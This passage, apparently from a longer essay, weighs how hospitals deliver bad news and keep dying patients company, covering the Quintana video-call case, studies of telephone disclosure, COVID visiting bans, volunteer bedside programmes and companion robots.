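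A robot can also move work from one group of staff to another. *Use of Robots in Critical Care* describes TUG, a robot cart that carries medicines around a hospital. It cut technicians' delivery time by 7.2 hours, which they used for other pharmacy tasks. But nurses had to take over sorting and storing the medicines from the technicians. They found the robot reliable but were unhappy about the added work. The sorting may have left them less time with patients, so a hospital that counted only the technicians' hours would have overestimated the staff time saved.

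## Bad news and dying

Many people who would let software set the rate of a dying patient's morphine drip still think a human should tell the patient in person that he is dying, however good the technology is and however closely staff supervise it. The best-known test of this view did not involve AI.

### A doctor on a screen

Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old with chronic lung disease, was unable to breathe when he arrived by ambulance at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Fremont, California, on a Sunday in March 2019. The next evening, a nurse told his granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, that a doctor would be making his rounds. A machine with a video screen rolled in, and the doctor on the screen told Quintana he had no lung left to work with. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Robot tells California man he’s dying; hospital defends telemedicine* reports that Wilharm asked whether the next step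 was hospice care at home. The doctor said he didn't know if Quintana would get home. Quintana died the next day.

The machine that headlines called a robot was only carrying a video call between Quintana and a doctor. A nurse was in the room but stayed silent, according to MPR News' *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (2019). The visit would therefore have satisfied a rule that a human must be in the room.

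His daughter Catherine objected that a doctor should have come to the bedside. She accepted video for routine results but not for telling people they are dying. CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die* reports that nobody had told her it was hospital policy. Quintana was also hard of hearing in one ear, and the machine couldn't reach the other side of the bed, so Wilharm had to repeat the news to him. His wife of 58 years wasn't there. When she complained, a nurse told her that this was how the hospital did things, according to RNZ's *Robot video-link death diagnosis* (2019).

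In a statement that ABC7 News printed in full, Kaiser said that doctors had already discussed the diagnosis and prognosis with the family in person, and that video let a small hospital provide an urgent evening consultation with a specialist. Kaiser also said it regretted falling short of the family's expectations. Both accounts could be true if Quintana already knew that he was dying but learned only that evening that he would probably never go home.

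In *Delivering Bad News Via Robot*, Klugman asks whether the problem was the screen itself, poor use of it, or poor delivery of the news. SPIKES, a protocol for giving bad news, begins with finding a quiet place and asking whom the patient wants present. The doctor then finds out what the patient already knows and how much they want to hear. By that standard, much of what the family described was poor preparation, and a doctor at the bedside could have made the same mistakes.

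Better preparation wouldn't have answered Catherine's main objection, though. Selinger and Caplan argue in *The Problem With Doctors Communicating via Robot is Attitudes About Technology* that some people would feel disrespected by even the kindest doctor on a screen. If a human on video struck the family as inhuman, software reading out words a doctor had approved would probably have seemed worse.

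The nurse could have sat on the side of Quintana's good ear, repeated what the doctor said and stayed after the call ended. He would have had the specialist's knowledge that evening and someone beside him to help him take it in. The hospital would have had to brief the nurse first and free her from other patients for perhaps half an hour.

### Bad news by telephone

A telephone call is a harder test than video because the doctor can't see the patient's face. Mueller, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The Disclosure of Bad News Over the Phone vs. in Person*, found 11 studies that compared telephone with in-person disclosure and pooled nine of them. Only three reported distress figures that could be pooled. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means more symptoms after a telephone call.

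| Symptoms | Studies | Patients | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 3 | 285 | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.35 |
| Depression | 3 | 284 | 0.10 | −0.30 to 0.49 |
| Post-traumatic stress | 2 | 171 | −0.01 | −0.48 to 0.36 |

The last interval is probably a misprint, since it is the same as the interval for one of the two studies and isn't centred on −0.01. Recombining the two studies gives about −0.31 to 0.29.

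None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. For depression, the true effect of a telephone call could be anything from a small benefit to a harm of nearly half a standard deviation. In one trial, Christensen and colleagues told people they carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Those told by telephone had more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress after 12 months than those told in person, though not after six weeks or six months. Their average depression score was well below the level that would worry a clinician.

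The trials also lost many of the people who cared most about how they got their results. In an American trial of genetic tests for cancer risk, 208 people declined to take part because they strongly preferred to hear in person. In a Danish trial with patients who might have lung cancer, 151 of 492 eligible patients refused to be assigned at random, and 105 of those chose the telephone.

Some patients may like the telephone because it is quicker. In a British study of women whose biopsy had found breast cancer, 88% of those told by telephone were satisfied, compared with 66% of those told in person. But 84% of the telephone group heard within a week, compared with 41% of the others. In an American survey of breast cancer patients, by contrast, 30% of those told by telephone reported low satisfaction, compared with 13% of those told in person. Patients who preferred or didn't mind the telephone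 were more likely to write that they just needed to know, while those who preferred or didn't mind hearing in person more often mentioned a personal touch.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that how clinicians break bad news may matter more than whether they do it by telephone. That is plausible for a cancer diagnosis or a genetic risk, particularly since specially trained staff gave the news in every study that measured distress. It is much less certain for someone in Quintana's position, because none of the studies concerned imminent death, video calls or news given to relatives, and the Danish trial took only patients whom doctors expected to live more than a month. The findings also don't show how patients would react to hearing the news from software.

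### What a distress score leaves out

A man who dies the day after hearing the news can't fill in a questionnaire a week later. Even for patients who live, the questionnaires measure symptoms such as worry and low mood, not whether someone treated them properly.

Toomey (2019), in *How to Think About Prognosis by Telemedicine*, notes that it is wrong for a doctor to laugh while telling patients they are dying. Even if those patients had the same anxiety scores as everyone else six weeks later, the doctor would still have wronged them. Equal scores therefore can't prove that a telephone call is as good as a visit. They don't prove that a call is worse either, because a doctor's absence from the room may not wrong patients the way laughing does.

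Toomey says we can decide that only if we know what matters in telling people they are dying and whether video can provide it. If only the information matters, a telephone will do. Joel Zivot, an intensive care doctor, thinks the doctor must also make a connection and show compassion, and says he did both by video at two in the morning with a family 200 miles away. Toomey suspects touch may matter more than Zivot allows. He compares the case to ending a relationship by text message, which most people think is wrong even when the message is well written.

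A distress score also doesn't measure what the patient does with the news. After the video call, Quintana told Wilharm who should have his belongings and made her promise to look after her grandmother. If the hospital had waited until morning for a doctor to come in person, he would have had less time for that conversation and might not have been well enough to have it.

### Deaths without visitors

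During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals and care homes kept many relatives away from dying people, including some who didn't have the virus. In *I have never felt so alone and vulnerable*, a study of people bereaved by cancer, almost all the participants were distressed by the restrictions on time with the dying person. Many felt guilty, and one woman was haunted by the thought that her mother had been alone and "must have been terrified". An Irish participant in *A public health model for bereavement care* described how a dying man's wife and children could only watch him through glass until the hospital let them in, when he was already in a coma.

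Absence may also make grief last longer. *Managing Grief of Bereaved Families During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Japan* explains that touching the body helps people grasp that someone has died. It also cites higher levels of grief in the Netherlands among people bereaved by COVID-19 than among those bereaved by natural causes. That comparison can't isolate the effect of absence, because deaths from COVID-19 were often sudden and governments had also restricted funerals.

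Much less is known about what the dying people themselves experienced. The daughter who pictured her mother's terror wasn't there, and her mother may have been frightened, unconscious, or comforted by a nurse. Researchers can't interview patients who have died, and *Live well, die well*, the plan for a large European study of dying patients, said there was no consensus on what to measure in the last days of life. It is still reasonable to think that many people who were awake suffered from their families' absence, though the evidence comes mainly from what we know about people in general rather than from bedside measurements.

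*Saying goodbye all alone with no close support was difficult* reports advice from Selman and colleagues that relatives should say goodbye in person where possible and get support for virtual contact too. This advice isn't evidence of how much a video farewell helps. A call may do more for the relative than for the patient. A daughter can say what she wanted to say, while her father may be too weak to make out her face on a tablet. Someone also has to hold the tablet for him, so a good video farewell usually needs a carer in the room.

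In these deaths, as in Quintana's case, the person the patient most needed, such as a spouse, could be missing even when staff were at the bedside, and a nurse who holds a dying patient's hand can't take that person's place.

### Volunteers at the bedside

Some dying people have no family to call. Sandra Clarke, a nurse in Eugene, Oregon, was needed elsewhere when a patient without visitors died. In 2001, she started No One Dies Alone, a programme whose volunteers take turns at the bedside. *'Compassionate presence'* (Catholic Health World, 2025) describes how volunteers in this and similar programmes read aloud, play music, moisten the patient's lips and call staff if they see signs of distress. They may hold the patient's hand unless the patient pulls it away. At two Michigan hospitals, volunteers spent three evenings reading *The Wall Street Journal* to a dying man because his daughter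 said he had never missed a day of it.

Keeping a dying patient company around the clock takes many people. Boston Medical Center's *Compassionate Companions Program* is for patients in about their last 72 hours of life. If each volunteer worked one four-hour shift, it would take 18 volunteers to stay with one patient for all 72 hours.

Most programmes probably provide much less. *iLIVE volunteer study* (McGlinchey, Mason and colleagues, 2025) covered new volunteer services at hospitals in the Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia, Spain and the United Kingdom. Its figures add up to about 1,085 hours with 717 patients, or about an hour and a half each. Some patients told volunteers about worries they hadn't shared with their families. On one British ward, a man who didn't trust any of the staff talked to volunteers about gardening, and a member of staff thought this had helped him to trust the team.

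Staff also valued the volunteers' help in watching over patients. A nurse in Slovenia no longer felt she had to keep going into the room in case the patient was lonely. That is a relief on a busy ward, but volunteers can't treat pain, so the ward has to make sure nurses still visit often enough to notice it.

McGlinchey and colleagues interviewed 20 volunteers and 20 staff, but no patients. Their study is good evidence of what volunteers do and that their colleagues appreciate it, but weaker evidence that dying people feel better because of it.

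### A robot in the volunteer's chair

A machine could do several of the volunteers' tasks, such as reading the newspaper aloud, playing music and alerting a nurse if the patient's breathing changed. But the arguments for artificial company are mostly about loneliness in general. *Why visiting one's ageing mother is not enough* calls it a bias to assume that only humans can relieve loneliness, and argues that adult children may sometimes have a duty to help a lonely parent get a pet or a robot.

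In *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, older people discussed what talking to a robot would be like in several situations, including after hearing bad news. They seemed comfortable talking about their feelings with it. But they thought it would suit people who had nobody else, and one man couldn't imagine choosing the robot over a person. The paper isn't about dying, though it comes close to the case of a patient without visitors.

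If such a patient is awake at three in the morning and no volunteer can come, a robot that plays his favourite music and can call a nurse seems better than silence, provided he wants it. The hospital should still look for a volunteer for the next night. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* (2026) reports the familiar objection that a machine doesn't really care. That objection is especially strong here, because a dying man may want to talk about his life to someone who will remember it after he dies.

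### Whether someone owes it to him to be there

At the Michigan hospitals, most patients are in a coma when their volunteer arrives. Some may still hear, and relatives may be glad that someone was there. If a patient had no relatives and certainly couldn't hear anything, his experience would be the same with a robot as with a volunteer, but many people would still want the volunteer to go.

One argument for requiring a person in the room is that a dying patient is owed a human witness as a matter of respect, whether or not he notices. No measured outcome could refute this. Most people would object on similar grounds to staff joking over a dead patient, who can't hear them. But the argument doesn't settle how much this respect should count against other needs. If only one volunteer is available and another patient is awake and afraid, the volunteer should go to the frightened patient.

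Respecting patients also means giving them a say. O magazine (2008) mentions a 40-year-old man who didn't want to die in front of his wife and young children but didn't want to die alone, so a stranger suited him better than his family. Someone else may want nobody there, and a volunteer who insisted on staying would be imposing her own idea of a good death. Another patient may want his results tonight from whoever has them. Klugman accepts giving news remotely when waiting for an in-person visit would mean a substantial delay, and waiting overnight is a substantial delay for a man with a day to live.

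A person should by default be in the room when a patient is told that he will die within days, although it is too strong to say that any moment always requires one. A patient who hears the news by video and minds very much can't have the conversation again, while one who wouldn't have minded loses little if a clinician sits with him. If no doctor can come in time, a nurse who knows what the specialist will say should be at the bedside during the call. Clinicians can reasonably offer to give less urgent news, such as a genetic risk, by telephone.

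Selinger and Caplan want hospitals to ask for consent to video on a form at admission. A man who arrives unable to breathe is unlikely to read it carefully. If a nurse instead asks him just before the call whether he would rather wait for a doctor in person, he will guess that the news is bad. A better time is when the doctor orders the scan. She can ask how he would like to hear the result, who should be with him, and whether he would want company if he became very ill. His answers may change as he gets sicker, so a nurse should ask again while he can still answer.
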